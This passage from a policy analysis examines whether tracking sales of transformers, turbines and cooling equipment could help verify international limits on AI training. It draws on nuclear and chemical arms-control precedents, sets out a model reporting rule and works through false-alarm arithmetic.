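Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States hold most of the leverage over chips, and it affects China most. Using that leverage weakens it. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports. Each Huawei chip that replaces an Nvidia one means one less sale by a company that might share its records with foreign verifiers.

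China has the stronger position in electrical equipment. It is the world's largest producer of the equipment that carries power to and within data centers, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Chinese state media put the country's share of world transformer capacity at about 60 percent, a figure that probably includes small distribution units. China's share of switchgear output is harder to establish. China also makes most of the world's household air conditioners and many large chillers, some of them in foreign-owned factories.

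The United States depends heavily on imported transformers. RMI estimates that American factories met only 20 percent of US demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of demand for distribution transformers. US imports of Chinese high-power transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited by Digital Watch.

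Trade values seem to point the other way. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* finds that China's share of US transformer imports fell from 27 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2025. But the customs category it uses also covers power converters and chargers, so the figures are a poor guide to large transformers. The group, which campaigns for tariffs, suspects that Chinese goods now arrive through Vietnam. Over those five years, China's transformer exports to Vietnam grew by $1.5 billion and US transformer imports from Vietnam grew by $1.4 billion. Vietnamese factories assembling Chinese parts could produce the same pattern. Either way, a verifier could not rely on the country of origin in a customs declaration to identify the maker.

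The United States depends more on Mexico than on China for switchgear. In 2025, Mexico supplied 40 percent of US switchgear imports by value, and China supplied 6 percent. The coalition considers the Mexican production genuine, because Mexico exported about 90 times as much switchgear to the United States as it bought from China. China's strongest position is in lithium-ion batteries, which are not in the table. It supplied 59 percent of US imports of these batteries in 2025 and makes 99 percent of a key material for the type that data centers increasingly use. However, an operator can use lead-acid batteries, an older technology, for backup, so lithium-ion batteries would do poorly on the need test.

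China's main weakness in this equipment is large gas turbines. Its three big manufacturers, Dongfang Electric, Harbin Electric and Shanghai Electric, built their heavy-duty turbines through partnerships with Mitsubishi, General Electric, Siemens and Ansaldo. Dongfang's own 50 MW model entered commercial service in 2023, and a state-backed company first test-fired a 300 MW design in 2024. Both are much less efficient than the best foreign machines. This dependence gives foreign governments less leverage than it might elsewhere, because China generates most of its electricity from coal, hydropower, wind and solar, and can power a data center without a gas turbine.

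An equipment register would therefore reveal more about American data centers than Chinese ones. Chinese transformer makers could report their sales to American sites, and the Chinese government could threaten to stop those sales. American, German and Japanese turbine makers could report much of the generating capacity that American data centers are buying. But a Chinese data center can run on Chinese transformers, breakers and chillers, so no foreign company would have sales records to share. Washington would probably not accept a rule that exposed its own construction more than its main rival's.

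If China withheld transformers, the United States would also have other suppliers, including Mexico, Canada and South Korea, though it would wait longer for deliveries. Ordinary electricity customers would be the most likely to suffer, since utilities buy most of the units. Reporting does much less damage than an embargo, and customs agencies already record exports by destination.

Foreign suppliers' reports would be most useful in countries that import nearly all their data center equipment, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia. A large data center there might combine American chips, Chinese transformers and German turbines. Each supplier's government would have a partial record of the site, so neither the United States nor China could hide the whole project by withholding its records. South Korea could report more than most countries because its companies make both high-bandwidth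 memory and large transformers.

### Will the shortage last long enough?

Manufacturers are expanding, and several of the new plants should open by 2028. These are the companies' own targets.

| Company | New capacity | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy | Large transformers, United States | 2027 |
| HD Hyundai Electric | Second transformer plant, Alabama | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy | Large transformer plant, Virginia | 2028 |
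| Hyosung Heavy Industries | Transformer plant expansion, Tennessee | 2028 |
| GE Vernova | Gas turbine output of 24 GW a year, then 30 GW | 2028, 2030 |
| SK Hynix | HBM packaging, Indiana | 2028 |
| Amkor | Chip packaging, Arizona | 2028 |

New factories can take several years to reach full production, as RMI points out, so a plant that opens in 2028 may do little to shorten waiting times before 2030. RMI expects shortages of grid equipment to last until at least then, which is consistent with Yao and Dvorkin's model. Wood Mackenzie expects the American shortage of power transformers to have mostly disappeared by 2030.

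Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, told S&P Global in January 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was "not really closing" and that he expected a good market for another 10 to 15 years. He benefits if customers believe this and order early. The company has committed more than $9 billion to expansion, but it builds only where orders or long-term agreements already cover the output.

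Manufacturers have reason to be cautious about adding capacity. Transformer makers cut theirs during an earlier slump, when buyers could get a unit within months. Gas turbine makers went through a worse slump, and General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business in 2017 after demand for large turbines collapsed. RMI reports that executives still question whether the current demand will last, which slows new investment and prolongs the shortage.

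An AI agreement could end the shortage. If governments restricted large training runs, developers would cancel some data centers, and suppliers would have spare equipment just as verifiers began to rely on long waiting lists. Data centers account for about a quarter of GE Vernova's turbine commitments, so even if all of those customers withdrew, the company would still have about 90 GW to build, which would take four and a half years at its 2026 rate. Transformer waits could shorten much faster if data centers cause up to two-thirds of the expected shortages, as the Johns Hopkins researchers estimate.

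After the shortage ended, turbines would still come from the same three main companies, so those companies' order books would remain useful. Transformer buyers, however, would have hundreds of suppliers ready to deliver quickly. If waits returned to their 2010 range of 5 to 16 months, a developer could order a transformer after breaking ground, and satellites would probably show the construction before the order appeared in a supplier's books.

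## Has tracking ordinary industrial equipment verified agreements before?

For decades, governments and UN inspectors have looked for secret weapons programs by tracking trade in pumps, machine tools, laboratory supplies and electrical parts. These goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. As with transformers and chillers, most of the buyers are ordinary businesses. The four closest precedents differ in who had to report a sale and whether anyone could check it afterwards.

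| Regime | Goods listed | Who reported | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq import monitoring, from 1996 | Chemical, biological, missile and nuclear goods, including dual-use items | Iraq and the supplier's government, before shipment | Inspect anywhere without notice, tag goods and have them impounded |
| Nuclear suppliers' dual-use list, from 1992 | Machine tools, special metals, pumps, electrical drives, test equipment | Exporters, to their own governments | Nothing under the list itself; some governments make their own checks |
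| IAEA Additional Protocol, from 1997 | Equipment specially made for nuclear use | Exporting governments, every quarter | Visit declared sites, usually with 24 hours' notice |
| Iran procurement channel, 2016 to 2025 | Nuclear equipment and the dual-use list | Exporting governments, before the sale | Visit the places where Iran used the nuclear equipment |

### Iraq's imports

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council expected to lift its trade embargo eventually and wanted a way to monitor Iraq's imports when it did. *Resolution 1051* (1996) created a system that gave inspectors information about sales to Iraq but did not license those sales. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) ran it for chemical, biological and missile programs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency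 (IAEA) ran it for nuclear ones.

The rules appear in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995*. A typical sale would go through four steps:

1. Iraq told a joint office in New York what it planned to buy, and the office gave the transaction a number.
2. The supplier's government sent its own notice before shipment, naming the seller, the item, the user and the expected date.
3. Copies of the contract and shipping documents traveled with the item from the border to the place of use.
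4. Inspectors could tag the item, confirm its location, and check whether Iraq was buying more than its civilian industry needed.

The double report was the most important part of the system, because a sale that only one side reported would stand out. If inspectors found a listed item that nobody had reported, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose and could have it destroyed. Transit countries had to tell the joint office if they learned that goods were really going to Iraq. The inspectors could also go anywhere in Iraq without notice, which no other import or export control allowed at the time.

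The system seems to have worked for the goods that Iraq declared. UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, found no evidence that Iraq tried to divert a declared import to a banned program between 1996 and 1998 (*Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes*, 2005). But during the same period, inspectors several times found listed goods that nobody had reported. Iraq said it had bought them on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders who had imported them.

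Inspectors also had trouble watching equipment they already knew about. In November 1997, during a dispute over American inspectors, Iraq moved significant pieces of monitored equipment out of view of UNSCOM's cameras, and someone tampered with the cameras. Later that month, inspectors found that someone had cut the power cables to the cameras at one site, which Iraqi officials blamed on a psychopath, according to UNSCOM (1998).

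The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) recorded that supplier governments kept sending their notices but Iraq stopped. During those four years Iraq used a state trading company, a local trader and a foreign trader to import at least 380 engines for a missile that UNMOVIC later ruled illegal. Supplier governments could not give notice of sales that the sellers hid.

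### What old purchase records revealed

Purchase records were more useful for uncovering Iraq's past programs than for preventing new purchases. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers that had supplied Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs before 1991, and about 80 foreign bank branches that had handled the payments. Many of these companies still had their files.

The most important case involved Iraq's purchases of growth media, an ordinary hospital supply used to culture bacteria. Inspectors traced the supplier from the original packaging on some of the media, and the supplier told them what types and quantities Iraq had bought. Inspectors used these figures to press Iraq, which admitted in 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons program.

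Before 1991, Iraq acquired equipment for its weapons programs using several methods that would also work for someone buying transformers. It bought chemical weapons equipment through a state oil-refining organization and laboratory equipment through its agriculture and health ministries. It obtained false end-user certificates, the documents in which a buyer states who will use the goods. It also stockpiled some items before it needed them and switched to suppliers in countries without export controls. For its biological program, Iraq mostly took equipment from civilian plants that had bought it legitimately, so the purchase records gave no sign of a weapons program.

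The inspectors' conclusions changed little over time. UNSCOM (1995) predicted that no single part of the monitoring would be enough. UNMOVIC (2006) judged that import monitoring had given a high degree of confidence that Iraq had not diverted dual-use goods. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, also by UNMOVIC, adds that the system became less effective without inspectors on the ground. These are the inspectors' own assessments, but the history supports them, since American-led searches after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

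### Electrical equipment under sanctions

The UN also controlled Iraq's imports of transformers, generators and turbines, though it was not looking for hidden electricity users. Under the oil-for-food program, Iraq could sell oil and spend the money on civilian goods, but a committee of Security Council members reviewed its contracts and could put any on hold. UN News' *Iraq* reports that members often cited missing technical details and possible military use as reasons for the holds. The contracts on hold at that time included orders for generators, water pumps and laboratory equipment.

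By the end of April 2000, the committee had 1,203 applications worth almost $2 billion on hold, a quarter of that value for electricity, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2000). Iraq's power stations could meet only about half of demand, and most of the country was losing power for an average of 12 hours a day. According to the report, the holds on two contracts at one power station might reduce the country's supply by up to 840 MW that summer. War damage and drought also contributed to the shortage.

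Some of the equipment got through, including a 400 MVA transformer that crews installed at the Mussaib power plant. UN monitors also followed gas turbines that Iraq sent to Britain for repair. Six monitors, who mainly checked oil equipment, visited about 22 warehouses and industrial sites a week. A small team can therefore follow large machines in a cooperative country. In May 2001, the committee approved a list of 100 electrical items that UN staff could clear without its review, according to UN News' *Iraq sanctions committee designates electricity-related items for quick approval* (2001).

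This experience is a reason not to require permission for purchases of electrical equipment, because the delays harm hospitals and water plants. Requiring only notice avoids most of this harm, which is one reason Resolution 1051 did not create a licensing system. Iraq never got the full benefit, however, because its purchases still went to the sanctions committee.

### The nuclear suppliers' lists

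The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their nuclear exports. The group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its first list covered reactors, enrichment machines and other equipment made for nuclear work. After 1991, inspectors learned how much of Iraq's nuclear program had relied on general industrial goods, and in 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

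The dual-use list separates suspicious goods from ordinary ones by technical performance. For example, a frequency changer controls the speed of an electric motor. Factories use millions of them, but the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium also need them to run their extremely fast motors. The list covers only frequency changers that can supply 40 volt-amperes or more, run at 600 hertz or more and hold their frequency to within 0.2 percent. Most factory motors need far less than 600 hertz, so most sales are exempt.

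The rule has also led several manufacturers of ordinary motor drives to cap their standard models just below 600 hertz so that customers don't need an export license. This is harmless if the cap is hard to remove, but it shows how quickly sellers adjust to a threshold.

Each government decides whether to license a sale and tells the others when it refuses one. Members agree to consult before making a sale that another member has refused, to keep a refused buyer from turning to another country. The group has no inspectors, but some governments check on goods after export. Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, an American program, as a model for AI hardware. Its officials check arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

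The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997, added a requirement that states adopting it tell the agency every quarter what listed equipment they exported, how much, and where the buyer intends to use it. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm the sale. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. The export reports cover only equipment specially made for nuclear use, so they would not include sales of general-purpose machine tools.

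Exporting states have 60 days after the end of each quarter to report, so the IAEA may not learn of a shipment for up to five months. That is soon enough for a centrifuge plant, which takes years to build, but a 90-day AI training run could be over by then.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, the European uranium enrichment firm. He took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought the parts separately, because export rules mostly covered complete systems.

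In 1978 Pakistan's agents ordered frequency changers, a type of power equipment, from the British branch of Emerson Electric, reportedly for a textile mill. A member of Parliament asked about the order that summer, and Britain tightened its controls within months, but Pakistan had already received some of the units.

From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges. No country in the network made a complete machine for Libya. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made metal parts and said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and power supplies, and traders in Dubai collected the shipments and sent them on with new paperwork.

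In October 2003, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program two months later. In early 2004 it told the IAEA that another container from the same ship had reached Libya after the search.

Spies inside the network, not export reports, exposed it. The reporting rules hardly applied to the countries involved, because Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Malaysia, Libya and the United Arab Emirates had no Additional Protocol in force at the time. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls, though states still differ greatly in how well they enforce them.

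A register of transformers would have the same weakness if countries with many brokers didn't join it. A transformer is much harder to ship through Dubai unnoticed than a box of machined tubes, but a violator could order the transformer's tank, core and coils from different factories.

### Iran's procurement channel

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear program. The agreement let Iran buy nuclear and dual-use goods for permitted purposes, but only through a single procurement channel. The exporting government sent each proposal to the Security Council with a certificate from Iran describing the end use. A working group of the parties, including Iran, normally reviewed the proposal within 20 to 30 working days. The Council then had five working days to object.

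The IAEA could visit the places where Iran used goods made specially for nuclear work. Iran had to let the exporting government check how it used dual-use goods. That government knew the equipment best, but it also had reason to protect its exporters.

The channel received about 40 proposals in its first three years and roughly 50 in all, and it approved about two-thirds of them. That is very few for Iran, a country of over 80 million people with a large oil industry. Banks and exporters were afraid of American sanctions even before the United States left the agreement in 2018, and some companies may not have known that their goods needed approval. The low count could also mean that Iran was buying outside the channel. Germany's domestic intelligence agency reported a high level of secret Iranian procurement in 2015, before the channel opened, and a marked fall in attempts to buy nuclear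 goods the following year.

The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of compliance. The channel ended in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of earlier UN sanctions. Iran, Russia and China consider that step invalid.

Iran could make many parts itself, so the 2015 nuclear deal also had the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge rotors and bellows, the parts that are hardest to make. Iran cut back this monitoring in February 2021 and had the cameras removed in June 2022. The agency said afterwards that it could no longer account for all the rotors and bellows that Iran had made, and import records could not supply the missing information.

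### Kemp's argument against supply controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks supply controls cannot stop a determined state from enriching uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that most had built a working machine largely on their own. The simplest useful centrifuge design dates from the Soviet program of the 1950s. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on it as a prisoner, rebuilt it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960 with a small staff.

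Kemp reasons that if a small team could do this with the tools of 1960, most industrial countries and many developing ones could do it now with machine tools and metals that no export list covers. A plant would need thousands of these machines, but making many copies of a proven design is ordinary factory work. He concludes that denying states the parts will not be enough, so governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

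Frequency changers support his argument. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009, searched for frequency changers made by two companies, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Iran. By then, Iran had a domestic source of equipment that Britain had tried to keep from Pakistan thirty years earlier.

The main reply to Kemp is that controls delay programs. Iran obtained centrifuge designs in 1987 but did not enrich uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006. UNMOVIC also credits export controls with causing shortages in Iraq's chemical program in the late 1980s and with blocking its purchase of large fermenters for biological weapons. Kemp's critics can add that the countries of most concern, including Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya, all sought equipment abroad, which suggests that building everything at home was harder than his history implies.

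But a state may buy abroad because it is quicker, even if it doesn't need to. Bad management can also cause delay. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that many nuclear programs failed because political leaders interfered with their scientists. On his account, this interference caused some of the delay credited to export controls.

Another reply is that even controls that cannot stop a program help governments find it. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who studies illicit nuclear trade, has long argued that suppliers who report suspicious orders give early warning. The growth media in Iraq are a good example. But this works only if the state buys something abroad, and the state Kemp describes would not have to.

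Kemp's argument is much stronger for transformers than for chips. A dozen engineers cannot build the EUV lithography machines used to make advanced chips, but dozens of countries already make transformers, switchgear and chillers, and China builds nearly all of its own.

### How uranium enrichment stopped showing up on the grid

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that bombs and most reactors need. Early enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a series of more than a thousand porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster, so each barrier enriches the gas a little. The compressors that push the gas through use enormous amounts of electricity. A centrifuge instead spins the gas, which moves the heavier atoms toward the wall. Its rotor turns in a vacuum with little friction, so it takes little power to keep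 spinning.

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). Producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, the IAEA's benchmark amount for one bomb, takes about 5,000 SWU. The table uses standard industry figures for electricity per SWU. Its large plant is the size of Eurodif, a French diffusion plant that could produce 10.8 million SWU a year.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
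|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | About 2,500 kWh | About 50 kWh |
| Average power to make one bomb's worth in a year | 1.4 MW | 0.03 MW |
| Average power for a plant the size of Eurodif | 3,100 MW | 62 MW |

Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant that used gaseous diffusion, took most of the output of three nuclear reactors next door. A centrifuge plant of the same capacity would use about as much electricity as a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. A centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year would need about 29 kilowatts, the same as 18 H100s. Crude centrifuges use more electricity than modern ones, but even at ten times the power it would need less than 300 kilowatts. A diffusion plant with the same output would need 1.4 MW by calculation, but nobody could build a practical one that small.

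Power use was a good clue to uranium enrichment while diffusion was the only method in large-scale use. In 1958 a Soviet magazine, *Ogonyok*, published a photograph of the control room of the Urals electricity grid. CIA analysts, with help from a Boston utility engineer, used the diagram on its wall and other sources to work out how much power was reaching nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant near Sverdlovsk. Henry Lowenhaupt, who led the work, described it in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967).

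By the time his article appeared, the clue was becoming unreliable. The Soviet Union had begun using centrifuges on an industrial scale at the same site in the early 1960s and kept the change secret until the late 1980s. American analysts appear to have missed it for years. Anyone who assumed the site used diffusion could have underestimated, by a factor of up to fifty, how much enriched uranium it could produce with a given amount of power.

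A verifier who assumed old chips when judging a site's transformers would make the same kind of mistake. The power needed to train an AI model of fixed ability could fall even faster. At the earlier combined rate of 4.2 times a year, it would fall fiftyfold in less than three years. If only chips improved, that would take almost twelve years.

Nuclear inspectors found other evidence when electricity use was no longer a useful sign of enrichment. Enrichment plants leave microscopic uranium particles on walls and clothing, and since the 1990s the IAEA has swiped surfaces with cloth to look for them. In 2003 its samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium particles that Iran had not declared. A computer leaves no such trace of the model it trained, so AI verifiers would have less other evidence to use if power data stopped being informative.

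### Which technologies are easier to control?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a general explanation for why some technologies are easier to control than others. They argue that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, but that technologies differ in two ways that affect inspections. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If that is hard, inspectors need much closer access to detect a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. If it is deeply integrated, close inspection exposes many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

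Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is deeply integrated into civilian industry and its military uses are difficult to distinguish from its civilian ones, because inspectors then need the most access where it does the most damage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarizes a contrast between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize from above. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may contain valuable trade secrets. Daley notes that the technology was only part of the reason talks on inspecting biological facilities failed, and that commercial secrecy, biodefense and export controls also contributed.

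Daley places large AI computing clusters between the two. They are big industrial sites, but a single cluster may do permitted research, commercial work and military analysis. An inspector who checks how it runs could learn how a company develops its models or how quickly a country could expand its computing.

Transformers and switchgear do badly on both questions because all kinds of buyers, including military bases, use the same units. A complete register would also map a country's grid, and a hostile government could use it to choose targets for sabotage. Large units can take two to three years to replace, so military planners would have good reason to resist the register. Turbines are a little easier because there are fewer of them and many are at known power stations, but a turbine's output also reveals how much spare power a country has.

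Cooling equipment is the closest parallel to the missile silo because a rival's satellites can already count a large site's cooling towers. Watching them requires no inspector and reveals little that the owner could have hidden. However, cooling equipment is no easier to attribute to AI than a transformer is. Purchase records for the towers would expose suppliers, prices and customers while adding only modestly to what is known about large sites.

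Daley warns that better analysis can make this tradeoff worse. Even a monthly power reading may show when a laboratory is preparing a new model if it is combined with satellite images and data on hiring and chip deliveries. If a government fears this, it will share less data, and the other side will have more doubts and ask for more access.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem over nuclear tests, because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

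## How would a reporting rule for this equipment work, and where would it fail?

Iraq's import monitoring worked best when the buyer and the supplier's government each reported a sale and inspectors could then visit the goods. Governments could try the same with transformers, generators and cooling units. Most published plans for AI agreements involve tracking chips and using electricity consumption as a clue to where data centers are, but they barely cover purchases of power and cooling equipment.

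### What published proposals say about evidence other than chips

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals into categories. Five proposals include monitoring power consumption, and six include satellite surveillance. Other categories cover chip registries, chip production and export controls on chipmaking machines, but none covers transformers, generators or cooling units. Koopmanschap and Barten merged similar policies, so they could have counted a brief mention of such equipment under a broader category.

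Wasil and colleagues come close to proposing that governments track this equipment. They suggest searching customs records for a sudden rise in a region's imports of AI processors "or other critical components" that the region's declared sites don't account for, but they don't say which components they mean. They also suggest estimating a site's FLOP from its energy use, measured with meters or taken from grid data that spies obtain. They expect such rough measurements to reveal only large violations. A violator could mask the energy use, put the data center inside a power plant, or buy through shell companies.

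Baker and colleagues include suppliers' records among 15 supplementary sources of evidence, along with financial audits and satellite images. They call these sources supplementary because each covers too little or can be evaded in a clear way. But avoiding one source can expose a violator to another. Their example is an underwater data center, which satellites would miss. Few companies know how to build one, and an employee of such a company might report it. A secret order for large gas turbines carries a similar risk, since three companies make most of them.

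In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, power monitoring is very useful for checking on other countries' clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents and has no role for smaller ones. Their supply-chain tracking extends to much smaller clusters, but it relies on the sales records of chip and server companies such as NVIDIA, Huawei, Dell and Supermicro. They also argue that governments could share electricity data fairly easily because it is less sensitive than other intelligence. But Daley warns that monthly power readings can reveal a laboratory's plans, which is a reason to doubt this.

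Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments can observe each other's investments in power infrastructure without cooperation. They think this shows the broad outline of a rival's AI effort but not what its computers are doing.

A 2026 IFP report recommends that American intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power, using intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply records. The list leaves out power and cooling equipment. IFP's reason for the search is that checks on declared data centers only work if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported ones, and this is also a reason to track that equipment.

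### A model rule

The following rule is a construction for analysis, not a published proposal. Its thresholds are choices that negotiators could change.

1. **Choose the equipment.** The rule covers transformers of 20 MVA or more, generators of 10 MW or more, and new grid connections of 20 MW or more. It also covers smaller transformers and generators when one buyer acquires 20 MW of them within a year. It leaves out switchgear, which is hard to trace and says little about a site's size.
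2. **Collect separate reports.** Makers, dealers and rental companies report each unit's serial number, rating, buyer and delivery address within 30 days of shipment. The site's owner declares its purpose, peak demand, cooling equipment and largest tenants. The utility reports the connection.
3. **Match the reports.** Verifiers add up the equipment delivered to each address and compare the total with the declared peak demand. They allow up to twice the declared demand, since owners buy spares and plan to expand.
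4. **Ask about mismatches.** The owner has 30 days to explain. Meanwhile, verifiers examine satellite images and the utility's load records.
5. **Inspect.** If the explanation fails, inspectors visit the site.

A 20 MVA transformer can supply about 12,000 H100s, which could perform about 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Rubin GPUs powered by the same transformer could perform about 8×10²⁵ FLOP in that time, using 16-bit arithmetic. The rule therefore suits a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, is barely adequate for 10²⁶, and would not work for the lower limits in some proposals.

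Suppose a company orders four 25 MVA transformers for a fertilizer plant and declares a peak demand of 30 MW. At a power factor of 0.95, the plant needs about 32 MVA of transformer capacity, or 63 MVA with the allowance for spares. The order totals 100 MVA, which leaves 37 MVA unexplained. That could supply about 22,000 H100s, so verifiers would ask the company what the extra capacity is for.

Most mismatches would have innocent causes, and the appropriate response depends on the type.

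| Mismatch | Likely innocent cause | What verifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| A maker reports a delivery that no owner declares | The unit is in storage | Visit the delivery address |
| An owner declares a unit that no maker reported | The unit is second-hand | Check the nameplate and ask the maker |
| Equipment exceeds twice the declared demand | The owner plans to expand | Compare building plans and power use |
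| The declared activity doesn't explain a steady load | The plant has a new process | Look inside the building |
| A unit is missing from its declared address | The owner sold it or sent it for repair | Ask for the new address and visit it |

Inspections could be short. Scher and colleagues observe that anyone who enters a large data center can immediately recognize it by its server racks and cooling equipment. Inspectors at the fertilizer plant would need to look into every large room, but they wouldn't need to learn how the plant makes fertilizer.

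The owner might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear verification, or that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. However, Harack and colleagues warn that a state might demand access for reasons unrelated to the agreement. To limit such abuse, the rule could require the state requesting a visit to show the mismatch to a panel from other countries.

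The steps from shipment to inspection could take two to three months. That is fast enough for a large transformer, which needs months of installation and testing, but too slow for turbines on trailers, which can start generating within weeks. Rental companies would have to report these turbines before shipping them.

### The false-alarm problem

Even a check with low error rates produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare enough. Suppose verifiers have a list of 2,000 candidate sites, two of which are undeclared data centers, and their check flags 95 percent of undeclared data centers and 2 percent of all other sites. On average, it would flag about 42 sites, and about 40 of those would be false alarms.

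On average, the check flags about 1.9 of the two undeclared sites and about 40 (2 percent) of the other 1,998. Inspectors would therefore visit about 42 sites to find about two undeclared ones.

With 30,000 candidate sites and the same two violations, the check produces 600 false alarms, so only about one flag in 300 is real. At the pace of the UN monitors in Iraq, who visited about 22 sites a week, inspectors would need about six months to visit all the flagged sites, compared with two weeks for 42 sites.

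Both list sizes are plausible. The highest estimates are about 1,300 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, without counting factories and other large users of electricity.

A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first, and verifiers inspect only the sites that both flag.

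| Candidate sites | Flags required | False alarms | Undeclared sites flagged, out of 2 | Share of flagged sites that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | One check | 40 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 2,000 | Both checks | 0.8 | 1.8 | 69% |
| 30,000 | One check | 600 | 1.9 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Both checks | 12 | 1.8 | 13% |

Requiring both flags cuts false alarms by a factor of 50, but it raises the chance of missing any one undeclared site from 5 percent to almost 10 percent. With only 2,000 candidates, verifiers could instead inspect every site that either check flagged. This would produce about 79 false alarms and miss one in 400 undeclared sites.

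These results depend on the two checks being independent. Satellite images and power records mostly are, but some sites, such as bitcoin mines, will cause false alarms in both. If the second check also flagged half of the first check's false alarms, inspectors would have 20 false alarms on the shorter list and 300 on the longer one. Evidence of a different kind, such as a report from an employee or a delivery of servers to the same address, would be more useful.

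The 95 and 2 percent are assumptions for the example, and nobody has measured them. IFP's proposal for a competition in AI verification suggests a way to measure them. Teams would run small computing clusters, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. In a similar exercise, one team could hide the purchase of 20 MW of equipment among real orders while another team tried to find it.

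Governments would also have to get used to false alarms. Even if every country complied, the check would flag 40 of the 2,000 sites. A government that treated each flag as an accusation could damage the agreement before inspectors found anything.

### Equipment bought before the agreement

Sales reports would not cover the tens of thousands of large transformers already in service. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 existing data centers have more than 10 MW of capacity, and a state could install a secret AI cluster in one without buying any heavy equipment. They also mention that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

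Owners could declare existing equipment when the agreement begins. Scher and colleagues propose a timetable for chips that starts with the biggest clusters. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take up to two years. The big clusters come first partly because 100,000 H100s at full speed could pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours.

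Utilities and factories could register substations in the same order, largest first. Verifiers could check many of the declarations against satellite or aerial images, since large substations usually stand outdoors. Registering substations would take much longer than registering chips, because they have so many owners, most of whom have nothing to do with AI.

A state might also stockpile transformers during the talks. Long lead times would limit this, since a transformer ordered when negotiations started might arrive two or three years later. Governments could reduce the risk further by asking manufacturers for records of several years of past orders. While the shortage lasts, an idle 100 MVA transformer is worth millions of dollars to a utility, so verifiers could reasonably ask why its owner hasn't sold it. Once the shortage ends, an idle unit will look much less suspicious.

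### Factories that already have enough power

A violator could power a hidden cluster from a working factory's supply. If the owner of an aluminum smelter that draws 300 MW diverted 10 percent of that power, the 30 MW could run nearly 19,000 H100s. The smelter's transformers, grid connection and total power use would stay the same, so the reports would show no discrepancy.

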